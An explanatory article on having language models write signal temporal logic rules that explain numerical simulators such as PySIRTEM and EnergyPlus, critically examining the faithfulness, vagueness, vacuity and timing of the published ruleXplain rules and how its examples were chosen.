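# Using language models to write symbolic rules that explain numerical models, and testing whether the rules are faithful

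## What it means to explain a numerical model with rules

A numerical model, such as an epidemic simulator, neural network, heating controller or fault detector, turns numbers into other numbers. Explaining such a model with rules means writing short formal if-then statements that together account for how its outputs depend on its inputs. The "if" part of each rule is the antecedent, the "then" part is the consequent, and the whole collection is a ruleset. Some researchers now have a large language model write the rules from examples of the numerical model's inputs and outputs. *Causality by Abstraction* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2026) describes one such system, ruleXplain, and applies it to an epidemic simulator and a building simulator.

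A language model can write a plausible rule about almost anything, so the hard part is finding out whether the rules are true of the numerical model.

### Why the behaviour is hard to read off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The model's equations are known because somebody wrote them, but they cover only a single small step, such as how many people fall ill or recover in a day. The behaviour that users care about, such as a second wave, comes out of a long chain of steps that feed back on one another. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, call a system complex when nobody can straightforwardly infer the behaviour of the whole from its parts.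 The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls the resulting condition "epistemic opacity". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extending Ourselves*, it arises when a computation runs too fast for people to follow in detail or when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs.

A quick look at the output of the epidemic simulator PySIRTEM can be misleading. In one experiment, Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2025), in *PySIRTEM*, let the testing rate fall for 75 days and then rise. Reported cases surged soon after testing began to rise, but actual infections gradually declined, and they peaked later and lower than in a run where testing kept falling. Anyone who watched only the reported cases would have concluded that testing made the epidemic worse. In another set of runs, which combined rising, falling and single-peaked trends in several rates, some of the rates interacted strongly. The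 effect of a testing policy depended on how the infection rate was changing at the time, so an analyst cannot judge either in isolation.

Engineers usually approach such systems with plots, with sensitivity analysis (which measures how much each input matters overall) or with feature attribution (which divides the credit for one output among the inputs). Palar and colleagues recommend combining the overall and local views, and they list systems that change over time among the open problems. Those systems are hard to explain with these methods because a plot of one run doesn't show what other inputs would have done. A ranking of inputs may show that one testing rate matters more than another, but usually not when it matters, in which direction, or in combination with what. Biswas and colleagues make the same criticism of statistical methods for time series, such as Granger causality, which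 checks whether the past of one series helps to predict another. These methods typically give an aggregate influence over the whole run and do not connect a particular input trend with a particular, delayed stretch of output.

A rule can make that connection. Paraphrased, one rule from ruleXplain's final ruleset for PySIRTEM is that if testing of people with symptoms stays low and testing of people without symptoms rises slowly throughout days 0 to 14, then infections enter a phase of initial growth at some point in days 15 to 29. The rule combines two conditions with a time window and a delay. Anyone with the simulator can try to refute it by entering testing rates that meet both conditions and checking whether initial growth follows in days 15 to 29. But the rule is coarse, because many different curves count as "initial growth" and nobody could use it to work out how many people will be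 ill on day 20.

### The two simulators and the task

PySIRTEM is one of the epidemic models that divide a population into groups, such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered, and compute the flows between them. It has five main compartments with 46 internal states, which cover things such as testing, quarantine, hospital treatment and waning immunity. It uses delay differential equations, in which the rate of change today can depend on the system's state some days ago.

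In ruleXplain, the inputs are two testing rates, one for people with symptoms and one for people without, each as a share of the total population. Each rate can change only once a week, so a 100-day run takes fifteen values of each. The paper calls the output "daily infected cases", but its appendix shows that this is the number of people currently infected on each day, not the number newly infected. The total weights infected people who have no symptoms, or none yet, by how readily they transmit the virus compared with people who have symptoms. All other settings, including the infection rate, stay constant.

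EnergyPlus is the US Department of Energy's simulator for whole buildings. Engineers, architects and researchers use it to model the energy that goes into heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and equipment, according to NREL's *Software*, the catalogue of the national laboratory that develops it. Here the inputs are the hourly outdoor air temperature and solar irradiance (the energy of the sunlight that reaches a horizontal surface) over 100 hours in the first days of January 1997. The output is the electricity use of a standard supermarket building, whose structure and equipment stay the same. The main text gives the location as Miami, but the appendix names a weather file for Washington Dulles airport in Virginia. Interpreting the rules physically would require knowing which is right, because a warm hour in January may well affect a supermarket's electricity use differently in the two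 climates.

Biswas and colleagues treat both simulators as black boxes, running them on chosen inputs without using the equations inside. They start from a baseline output, the trajectory (the values over time in a single run) that the ruleset is to explain. For PySIRTEM, it comes from American case data for March to June 2020. An optimiser searches for twenty different inputs that all lead to nearly this output, and a clustering step picks a few representatives. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (now an old model), receives these examples as anonymous series, with no hint that they concern epidemics or buildings, and writes a first ruleset. It then uses its rules to compose a new input, and the simulator runs on that input. If the result is too far from the baseline, the language model revises the rules and tries again. Finally, the researchers test the rules, for example by checking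 whether they help produce inputs for outputs that were not used to write the rules.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, fidelity and accuracy

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which will produce plausible explanations even though nothing ensures that they describe what the model did. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

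This problem is worse when a language model writes the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The models in those studies were explaining their own answers, but there is little reason to think that readers are harder to persuade when the subject is a simulator. Most people would accept a rule in which heavy testing comes before a fall in infections, whether or not PySIRTEM behaves that way, because it agrees with what they already believe about epidemics. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

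When an explanation can itself produce outputs, as a list of rules can, its fidelity is a score for how well it mimics the model on a stated set of inputs. Suppose that a ruleset agrees with PySIRTEM in 95 of 100 runs, and that testing rates barely change in any of them. Its fidelity on those runs is 95 per cent, but how well it would mimic the simulator after a sudden spike in testing remains unknown. A rule can also score highly because the model's output never varies. If infections peaked in the sixth week of every possible run, any rule that ended in "then a peak forms in the sixth week" would agree with the simulator every time, whatever its antecedent. Fidelity is therefore evidence of faithfulness, and the strength of that evidence depends on the choice of inputs.

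Faithfulness to a simulator is separate from accuracy about the world. Simulation builders use "validation" to mean checking whether a model represents its target well enough for its purpose, and a ruleset can be perfectly faithful to a simulator that fails this check. If PySIRTEM gets the effect of testing in Arizona in 2020 wrong, a faithful ruleset will and should contain the same error, since finding such errors is one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation. Changing the rules to match an epidemiology textbook would make them more accurate but less faithful to the simulator.

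The same reasoning applies to rules learned from labelled data, where the mistake is easier to make. For example, a neural network might be trained to raise alarms using sensor records that engineers have marked as "fault" or "normal". A rule learner that works from the engineers' labels will find rules that describe the data, not necessarily the network. If the network misses slow leaks, the learner may still produce a rule for slow leaks that fits the data but is false of the network. Explaining the network requires fitting and testing the rules on the network's own alarms instead of the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human-provided labels from tests of faithfulness on similar grounds, because an explanation has to cover a model's wrong outputs just as well as its right ones.

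### Same behaviour, different mechanism

So far "true of the model" has meant true of its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg use a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They point out that many tests infer reasoning from outputs by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It is fairly safe to assume that rules whose outputs differ from the model's cannot be a correct account of how it works. The assumption that matching predictions imply matching reasoning is much weaker, and surrogates can be counterexamples. A surrogate is a fast emulator that engineers train to approximate a slow simulator from a sample of its runs. A neural network trained in this way on PySIRTEM might produce almost the same infection curves without containing any compartments or delay equations. A rule about the curves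 would then be true of both systems, although they work in entirely different ways.

Rules can be faithful to a model's behaviour, meaning that they match what the model does, or to its mechanism, meaning that they also describe how the model does it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability pursue faithfulness to the mechanism by reverse-engineering the internal representations and computations of neural networks. ruleXplain offers only behavioural faithfulness, and Biswas and colleagues state that they do not try to recover the simulator's "ground-truth" rules.

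How much is lost depends on the model. PySIRTEM's equations and code already document its mechanism. Its users lack a readable account of what that mechanism does over 100 days, which a behavioural ruleset could supply. A neural network has no comparable documentation, so even an excellent behavioural ruleset would leave its mechanism as obscure as before. Treating either model as a black box still allows causal claims about inputs and outputs, because an experimenter can change one input, such as a testing rate in PySIRTEM, hold everything else constant and run the model again.

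### Explanation as an aid to prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the behavioural idea into a measurement. On their definition, an explanation is faithful if people who have it can better foresee what the model will do when it receives related inputs. They have an observer make the prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, their score is

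(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 80 to 86 per cent has closed 6 of the 20 missing points, which gives a score of 30 per cent. Subtracting A₀ is what makes the measure useful, because an explanation earns no credit for what the observer could have guessed anyway.

The study tested 18 language models that answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. The related questions differed from the originals in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, served as observers. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

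The definition has limits, most of which the paper mentions. The score depends on which related inputs the experimenter picks. If the inputs change only one feature at a time, the test misses interactions. If they are too far from the original, the observer needs background knowledge that no explanation of a single answer could contain. The score is also an average, which Mayne and colleagues warn may not be enough where safety is at stake. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

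Better prediction also doesn't show that an explanation names the model's real criteria. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, and the replacements helped almost as much. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. They take the difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The small size of the difference is probably more relevant to rules about simulators, because the language model in ruleXplain always explains a system other than itself. It seems that such explanations can still have real predictive value, but their predictive success supports claims about the system's behaviour and very little about its mechanism.

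No ruleset will pass such tests on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies and must therefore be wrong on some inputs, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all. For a ruleset, this means asking whether each rule is true of the model, so that the consequent follows when the inputs satisfy the antecedent; whether the consequent would have held anyway, whatever the inputs; and whether the rule still holds for inputs and outputs beyond the few examples from which the language model wrote it. The second question matters for PySIRTEM because Biswas and colleagues suspect that the constant infection rate largely fixes the timing of the peak and the decline.

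## Choosing the language the rules are written in

A rule can only be true or false of a simulator if it is definitely true or false of each run. "If testing stays low, infections soon grow" fails this condition because two people looking at the same run can disagree about what counts as "low", "soon" and "grow". Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran object to language models' free-text explanations of robots because nobody can formally verify them, so they write explanations in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens and when (*Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, 2026). Biswas and colleagues chose a notation from the same family for ruleXplain. They adopted its symbols but not all of their definitions, so it takes some work to establish what the published rules mean.

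### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that vary over time. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced it, and engineers now use it to check simulations of circuits, robots and control systems. An example in a later article by Maler and Nickovic requires the size of a signal to stay below 6 at all times and, whenever a trigger switches on, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

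The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, usually an inequality such as x < 0.10, which is true or false at each moment. "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates in the ordinary way. Two more operators deal with time:

- □[a,b] φ, read "always φ", is true if φ holds at every moment from a to b.
- ◇[a,b] φ, read "eventually φ", is true if φ holds at one or more moments from a to b.

The times in brackets count from the moment of evaluation. For a formula that stands alone, this is the start of the run, so □[0,14] covers days 0 to 14. Inside another temporal operator, the times count from each day the outer operator covers, so □[0,70] ◇[0,14] φ means that on every day up to day 70, φ holds that day or within the next two weeks.

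An implication, A → B, is shorthand for "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false.

STL formulas also have a numerical interpretation, called robustness, which measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. For the predicate x < c, robustness is the margin c − x. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the minimum robustness of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum over the window, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

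Suppose the testing rate in three successive weeks is 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. For "always below 0.10", the margins are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 0.02. For "always below 0.07", the margins are 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, so the series violates the formula by 0.01. The series satisfies "eventually above 0.07" by 0.01, which is the margin in the last week, the only week with a rate above 0.07.

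*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) explains what these numbers guarantee. A positive value means that the formula is true, a negative value means that it is false, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the value is a safety margin, so any series that differs from the one above by less than 0.02 in every week will also stay below 0.10. A search program can use robustness to try to refute a rule, by looking for inputs that push the value down towards zero. Robustness can also serve as a measurement of the time series themselves. *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) presents the design of a classifier that describes each time series by its robustness on a fixed list of formulas, then gives the most influential formulas as the explanation.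 The researchers had not yet run the main experiments.

### ruleXplain's grammar

Every rule in ruleXplain has the same form:

□[t₁,t₂] (Trend(X₁) ∧ Trend(X₂)) → ◇[t₃,t₄] Phase(Y)

X₁ and X₂ are the inputs, Y is the output and ∧ means "and". In words: if these two input trends persist from t₁ to t₂, then this output phase occurs at some point from t₃ to t₄. The language model has to pick each trend from a list of seven (Low, LowModerate, Moderate, HighStable, SlowRise, SharpSpike and DipThenRise) and each phase from a list of five (InitialGrowth, PeakFormation, PostPeak, Decline and Resurgence). The final ruleset for the epidemic simulator PySIRTEM has six rules:

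| Rule | Input window (days) | Testing, people with symptoms | Testing, people without symptoms | Output window (days) | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0–14 | Low | SlowRise | 15–29 | InitialGrowth |
| R2 | 14–28 | Moderate | SlowRise | 29–43 | PeakFormation |
| R3 | 28–42 | SharpSpike | Low | 43–57 | PostPeak |
| R4 | 42–56 | DipThenRise | Low | 57–71 | Decline |
| R5 | 56–70 | SlowRise | HighStable | 71–85 | Resurgence |
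| R6 | 70–100 | Moderate | SlowRise | 85–100 | PeakFormation |

R3 means that if testing of people with symptoms spikes sharply and testing of people without symptoms stays low throughout days 28 to 42, infections are past their peak at some point in days 43 to 57.

A vocabulary this small is quick to learn, and it makes two rulesets easy to compare line by line. Descriptive names may also help the language model. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Logic Tree Extraction for Event Sequence Explanation from LLMs* that GPT got worse at predicting the next event in a sequence when they replaced meaningful event names with numbers.

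### Labels without definitions

Biswas and colleagues do not define any of the twelve labels numerically, so a testing rate of 0.06 could be Low, LowModerate or Moderate, and the cut-offs could differ between the two testing rates. The choice is left to the language model, which may interpret a label one way when it writes a rule and another way when it turns the rule back into numbers. Without cut-offs, nobody can calculate how robust a rule is, or even check whether it is true. If a run seems to contradict R1, a defender of the rule can always reply that testing wasn't Low in that run.

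SharpSpike is harder to define than Low. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues report that the literature uses 16 different features to detect a spike. They settle on its height, its width and the steepness of each side. They then compare this with a definition from the car industry, under which a spike is a steep rise followed within a set time by a steep fall. In one example, an engineer wants spikes higher than 2. The car-industry definition accepts a signal whose peak is too small, because its rise and fall are steep enough, while theirs rejects it. Whether a rule about a SharpSpike in testing is true could therefore depend on which reasonable definition is used.

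Rule R5 in the EnergyPlus ruleset suggests that the language model may have used the labels loosely. It describes solar irradiance as HighStable from hour 30 to hour 42, which is 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. if hour 0 is midnight. Over those hours, real January sunlight rises from zero to a peak around noon and falls back to zero. Either HighStable covers large changes, or the inputs behind the rule do not closely resemble real weather.

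### "Always" needs something that is true at a moment

A threshold would be enough to define Low, since "always Low" would then mean that the rate is below the threshold on every day of the window. SlowRise needs more than a threshold because a rise is a property of a stretch of time, not of a single day, so "always SlowRise" has no standard meaning in STL.

The condition can be repaired by dropping "always" and testing the whole window once for the trend. Reading it as "on each day, the rate is rising" would not work, because testing rates in PySIRTEM change only once a week, so no permitted input would satisfy it. *Mining Shape Expressions with ShapeIt* (2021) describes a notation for such whole-window tests that uses straight lines, each with a slope, an offset and a duration. A stretch of data matches if its mean squared distance from some permitted line is below a stated limit. SlowRise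 would be one line with a small positive slope, DipThenRise a falling line followed by a rising one, and SharpSpike a steep rise followed by a steep fall. Because of the error limit, an otherwise steady rise can still match if one week is slightly low.

If trends are treated as shapes, some windows contain too few full weeks to show them. If weeks start on day 0, a window such as days 42 to 56 contains two full weeks and the first day of a third. A dip followed by a rise needs at least three weekly values, as does a spike. R3 and R4 can therefore hold only by using the value for the week that starts on the last day of the window, and most of that week belongs to the next rule.

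That shared last day also creates a conflict between Low and Moderate. Day 14 is in the input windows of both R1 and R2, but R1 requires testing of people with symptoms to be Low on that day and R2 requires it to be Moderate. If the two labels exclude each other, no input can satisfy both antecedents, so at least one of the rules does not apply in any given run. Biswas and colleagues surely did not intend this, and ending the first window on day 13 would fix it, but a program that evaluated the published formulas literally would have this conflict.

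### Rules that hold because they never apply

A rule A → B means "not A, or B", so it is true of every run in which A is false. Logicians call this vacuous truth. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard example, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never receives a request. The paper quotes researchers at IBM who found that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously when they first verified a new hardware design, and that such passes always indicated a real problem.

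Robustness does not solve this problem and can make it worse. The robustness of A → B is the larger of the robustness of B and the negated robustness of A. In the rule "if testing is always below 0.07, then infections eventually fall", the antecedent has robustness −0.01 on a run with testing rates of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. The whole rule therefore has robustness of at least 0.01, whatever infections do. If the last rate were 0.20, the rule would score at least 0.13, although the run would be even less relevant to it.

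The remedy is to check the antecedent separately. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, automate this check. They derive from each rule a second formula stating that the antecedent never holds during the period when it could matter. Their program reports any run that satisfies this second formula to the user, because such a run is useless as a test of the rule.

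Such runs would be normal for ruleXplain. Two inputs with seven possible trends each give 49 pairs of trends per window, of which the PySIRTEM ruleset covers one. Randomly chosen testing rates would rarely trigger any of the six rules, so all six could pass thousands of runs without their predictions being tested.

A rule can also be vacuous because its antecedent is irrelevant. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe an early definition under which part of a formula is irrelevant if replacing it with anything else leaves the formula true. By that definition, R2's antecedent would be irrelevant if the constant infection rate caused a peak to form in days 29 to 43 whatever the testing rates were.

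People make such mistakes too, even with training. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked for a formalisation of the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds a car's speed will go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

◇[0,30] ((v > 100) → □[0,20] (v > 100)),

which is true of every possible journey. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the implication is vacuously true at that moment, and "eventually" needs only one such moment. If the speed is above 100 the whole time, the implication is true at the start. The respondent needed "and" where the formula has an arrow. In a separate study, twenty people from a university and ten from industry wrote formulas with a graphical tool. The automatic checks found logical faults in 19 of 87 formulas: five failed the check for formulas that are always true or can never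 be true, nine had redundant parts and five had parts that made no difference. The checks could not tell whether the other 68 expressed what their authors meant.

### Fixed dates

Dokhanchi and colleagues also give an example of a rule that applies more than once:

□[0,30] ((speed > 100) → □[0,40] (rpm > 4000)).

If the speed is above 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the engine must run at over 4000 revolutions per minute for the next 40 seconds. The outer "always" applies the rule at every moment in those 30 seconds, so the 40-second window is measured from whenever the condition is met.

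ruleXplain's template has no outer "always". Its windows are fixed to particular days of the run, and each rule gets one chance to apply. If the testing pattern in R1 occurs in days 21 to 35 instead of days 0 to 14, whatever follows neither supports R1 nor counts against it. Taken literally, the six rules are closer to a set of captions for one epidemic curve than to laws about testing and infection.

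Sliding the windows would make R1 a much stronger claim, but probably a false one. The same two weeks of testing will have a different effect early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, than later, when many people are immune. A general rule would need a condition about the state of the epidemic, such as "while infections are still below 1,000", but the template allows only inputs in the antecedent.

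The EnergyPlus ruleset comes closer to general rules. It has thirteen rules, but only five different combinations of trends and phase. "Low temperature and Low sunlight, then Decline" appears five times, and "DipThenRise temperature and LowModerate sunlight, then PostPeak" four times. Each phase always has the same antecedent, so five sliding rules could replace the thirteen. However, all five windows for Decline include the hours from midnight to six, if hour 0 is midnight. The EnergyPlus input file for a building also contains occupancy schedules, so electricity use may fall at night because the supermarket is empty. A rule based only on the time of day might do just as well as one based on the weather, and we can't tell from the published rules which explanation is right.

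### The missing delays

Biswas and colleagues present their language as a way to express delayed effects. They define the delay as t₃ − t₂, the time from the end of the input window to the start of the output window, and a rule can require this delay to be positive. The published rules contain little information about delays.

In R1 to R5 for PySIRTEM, the delay is always exactly one day because of how the windows are spaced. The input windows are 14 days long and follow one another without gaps, as the prompt requires, and each output window opens 15 days after its input window opens, which is one day after the input window closes. The delay therefore doesn't show that infections respond to testing after one day. Under R1, a change in testing between day 0 and day 14 goes with growth that may appear between day 15 and day 29, so the true lag could be anything from 1 to 29 days.

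In R6 the output window opens on day 85, fifteen days before the input window closes on day 100. Any set of rules that follows the prompt must break the definition of delay at least once, because the prompt requires the input windows to cover all 100 days. The last input window must then end when the run ends, which leaves no time for a delayed effect.

None of the thirteen EnergyPlus rules has a delay. Each output window opens in the same hour as its input window, and in the first twelve rules the output window closes an hour before the input window does. The first rule requires low temperature and low sunlight over hours 0 to 9 and predicts a decline within hours 0 to 8. The decline could come in hour 1, eight hours before the condition that supposedly causes it is complete. These rules therefore describe things that happen together. The timing isn't necessarily wrong, since a building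 may well respond to the weather within the hour.

The thirteenth rule's input window runs to hour 102, but the simulation lasts only 100 hours. The rule is still either true or false under a convention that Bartocci and colleagues describe, in which "always" counts as satisfied if nothing violates it before the data end.

"Eventually" adds to the vagueness about timing. It is in effect a long "or" (on day 15, or day 16, and so on), so a wider window makes the rule easier to satisfy. Yuasa and colleagues call explanations "loose" when they are satisfied but offer little insight, and their strictness score penalises every "or". With windows of 15 days, ruleXplain's rules are fairly loose. Narrower windows would make them easier to falsify and more informative.

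### Other formats

The language model can instead write each rule as a short Python function, as in ARGOS, a system for detecting anomalies in time series. Python can express things that plain STL cannot. As Boufaied and colleagues point out, an STL formula cannot refer to a signal's value at another moment, so it cannot express "infections grow by 10 per cent in a week" unless somebody first computes weekly growth as a separate signal. A Python function must also contain actual numbers before it will run, so it cannot leave Low undefined.

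Language models are also trained on far more Python than temporal logic. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested them on TLA+, a language for specifying how software may behave, with only a few hundred public modules. At best, 26.6 per cent of the specifications parsed and 8.6 per cent were correct. The tests included CodeLLaMA, a model from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems. The gap between parsing and being correct will probably last longer. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a compact model translated English into temporal logic with almost perfect syntax, but only 68.5 per cent of its formulas had the right meaning, rising to 78.6 per cent with examples and a grammar checker. Biswas and colleagues describe their extracted rules as syntactically valid, which is easier to achieve than the right meaning.

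Python places few limits on how a rule is written, so a function can grow to fifty lines of special cases that reproduce the examples without explaining anything. No program can decide in general whether two Python functions always agree. Logic has better tools for checking rules. The checks by Dokhanchi and colleagues can detect, without running any simulation, that a formula is always true, though one of them took eleven hours. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) combines the two formats by having the language model write Python that calls ready-made functions for "and", "always" and other operators. Running the code produces a temporal formula with no missing brackets or operands.

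Logic trees suit records of separate events, such as a patient's symptoms and treatments. In the system by Song and colleagues, a language model proposes chains of events that lead to a target event. For example, putting an object into a box requires opening the box and picking up the object. Each chain gets a weight, and the weighted chains determine how likely the target event is at each moment. The system then scores the trees by how probable they make the events that occurred. The advantage over ruleXplain is that a rule can be mostly right and does not depend on fixed dates. But to use a logic tree with infection curves, somebody would first have to identify events in the data by deciding what counts as a peak or a surge in testing, which would bring back the problem of undefined labels.

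An equation has no undefined labels and isn't vacuous, because it gives a number for every input and the error in that number can be measured. It is probably the best available explanation of a simple, smooth relationship, such as electricity use against outdoor temperature in a steady state. It is less promising for PySIRTEM, which already consists of equations that nobody can follow over 100 days. A formula that accurately predicted the infection curve from thirty weekly testing rates would probably be too long to be a useful explanation.

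For simulators like these two, it seems most sensible to write the structure of each rule in temporal logic, using "always" and "eventually", and to define each label in code.

### Making one rule computable

R1 shows how little this takes. Below, `s` and `a` are the weekly testing rates for people with and without symptoms, and `y` is the number of people infected on each day. The thresholds are invented.

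```python
def rule_1(s, a, y):
    low = all(s[k] < 0.04 for k in (0, 1, 2))
    slow_rise = all(0.005 <= a[k+1] - a[k] <= 0.03 for k in (0, 1))
    if not (low and slow_rise):
        return "not triggered"
    growth = any(y[t] == max(y[:t+1]) and y[t+7] >= 1.10 * y[t]
                 for t in range(15, 23))
    return "holds" if growth else "violated"
```

Low now means below 0.04 in each of the three weeks the window touches. SlowRise means the rate rises by 0.005 to 0.03 from each week to the next. InitialGrowth means infections rise by at least 10 per cent in some week between days 15 and 29, starting from a level that no earlier day exceeded. The condition about earlier days separates initial growth from a resurgence after a higher peak.

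Suppose the testing rate for people with symptoms stays at 0.02, and the weekly rates for people without symptoms are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. The weekly rises are 0.01 and 0.02, so the rule applies, and the function returns "holds" or "violated" depending on the infection curve. If the last rate is 0.10 instead, the second rise is 0.04, which is too fast for the rule to apply, and the function returns "not triggered". This third result keeps vacuous passes from being counted as successes.

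The function could return robustness instead of a verdict, but the margins would first need a common scale, since a margin of 0.01 in testing rate is not comparable to a margin of 0.01 in weekly growth. Yuasa and colleagues create a common scale by dividing each margin by its largest possible value.

The rewritten rule is also easier to refute, and some of the published rules might fail if they were rewritten this way. Another analyst might prefer 0.05 to 0.04 as the cut-off for Low, and there is no correct value, but the cut-off has to be chosen before the test. If analysts can move it after seeing which runs violate the rule, they can make almost any rule appear to hold, as they can when Low is left undefined.

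## Choosing the examples and writing the first prompt

A language model can write plausible rules about a simulator from its training alone, so the examples in its prompt need to be able to show that a plausible rule is wrong. Biswas and colleagues select ruleXplain's examples with some care, but their criterion makes the examples nearly useless for exposing wrong rules.

### How ruleXplain selects its examples

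The search starts from the baseline output, such as the infection curve for March to June 2020, and looks for inputs that reproduce it. It adds each input it finds to an archive, then looks for another that differs from those already there. For each new input X, an optimiser minimises

L(Y, Y_base) − λ · D(X, A)

within set limits on the input values. The terms are:

- L is the error. Y is the output that the simulator produces from X, and L is the average of (Y − Y_base)² over the 100 time steps.
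- D is the diversity, and A is the archive. To compare X with one archived input, the program takes the absolute difference between the two values at each time step, divides it by the archived value, averages over time and adds the results for the two input variables. D is the average of these comparisons over the whole archive.
- λ is a weight that the user chooses.

Because of the minus sign, the optimiser can choose a more unusual input even if it fits somewhat worse. Suppose the archive holds one testing schedule, in which both rates are always 0.05, and this schedule reproduces the baseline perfectly. A new schedule that doubles one rate and leaves the other unchanged has a diversity of 1. If its infections differ from the baseline by 100 people every day, its error is 10,000, so it ties with a copy of the archived schedule when λ is 10,000. If λ were 100, the same diversity would offset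 a difference of only 10 people a day.

Dividing by the archived value has odd effects. A change from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100 per cent, but the reverse counts as only 50. One EnergyPlus input is temperature in degrees Celsius, so a rise from 1 to 3 degrees counts eleven times as much as a rise from 11 to 13. Real solar irradiance is zero at night, so the published formula would then divide by zero unless the limits or the code prevent it. Averaging over the archive also does little to prevent repetition. If two archived inputs are very different, an exact copy of one still scores well because it is far from the other. Using the distance to the nearest archived input would give every copy a score of zero.

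Biswas and colleagues collect twenty inputs in this way and then select a smaller set. For PySIRTEM, they describe each input by its thirty weekly values. UMAP turns each list of values into a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar inputs tend to be close together. K-means clustering then divides the points into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average position of its points. They put one representative of each group in the prompt to keep the variety while dropping near-duplicates, which might otherwise lead the language model to write rules that are too specific.

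Twenty points are very few for this procedure. K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. The paper's text doesn't give the number of groups. Distances on a UMAP map are also only loosely related to distances between the inputs. It would probably be simpler, and no worse, to skip the map and pick the inputs whose weekly values differ most.

### Many inputs, one output

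These are details. A more serious problem is that every example has nearly the same output.

Biswas and colleagues call their inputs "counterfactual", but that term normally describes a change that alters the outcome, such as a smaller loan request that the bank would have approved. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) uses the terms "semi-factual" and "even if" for explanations in which the change doesn't alter the outcome, as in "even if you had asked for less, the bank would have refused". ruleXplain's search tends to produce semi-factuals because it looks for large changes in the input that leave the output the same. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) points out that people often use such explanations to argue that a feature matters less than it first seemed.

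On that reading, ruleXplain's examples are evidence against its rules. If twenty very different testing schedules all lead to the same infection curve, the obvious hypothesis is that testing hardly affects the curve, at least within the permitted range. Something else would then have to produce the curve, possibly the infection rate, which is the same in every run and which Biswas and colleagues call the "primary driver" of the disease. When they later had the language model write inputs without any rules or examples, the peak and the decline still came at about the right time.

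The other possibility is that testing matters a lot but its effects cancel out. More testing of people with symptoms might make up for less testing of people without. An analyst can tell these hypotheses apart by running the simulator on a few hundred random schedules from the permitted range. If the infection curves differ widely, the twenty schedules have something special in common that is worth explaining. If the curves all look like the baseline, rules about testing have little to explain. This check needs no language model and makes sense to do before writing any rules.

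The examples also cannot contradict any rule about the baseline, because a run can contradict a rule only if the rule's consequent is false of that run. If infections enter initial growth in days 15 to 29 of the baseline, they do so in every example, so R1's consequent is never false. R1's antecedent is Low and SlowRise, but any of the other 48 pairs of trends would fit the examples equally well. With 49 possible pairs for each of six windows, there are 49⁶, or about 14 billion, rulesets that the examples do not contradict.

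A sensible author would still prefer antecedents that occur in the examples, but this doesn't help much. If every example satisfies R1's antecedent, the examples are not very diverse in the first two weeks. If only some satisfy it, initial growth also occurs in examples that don't.

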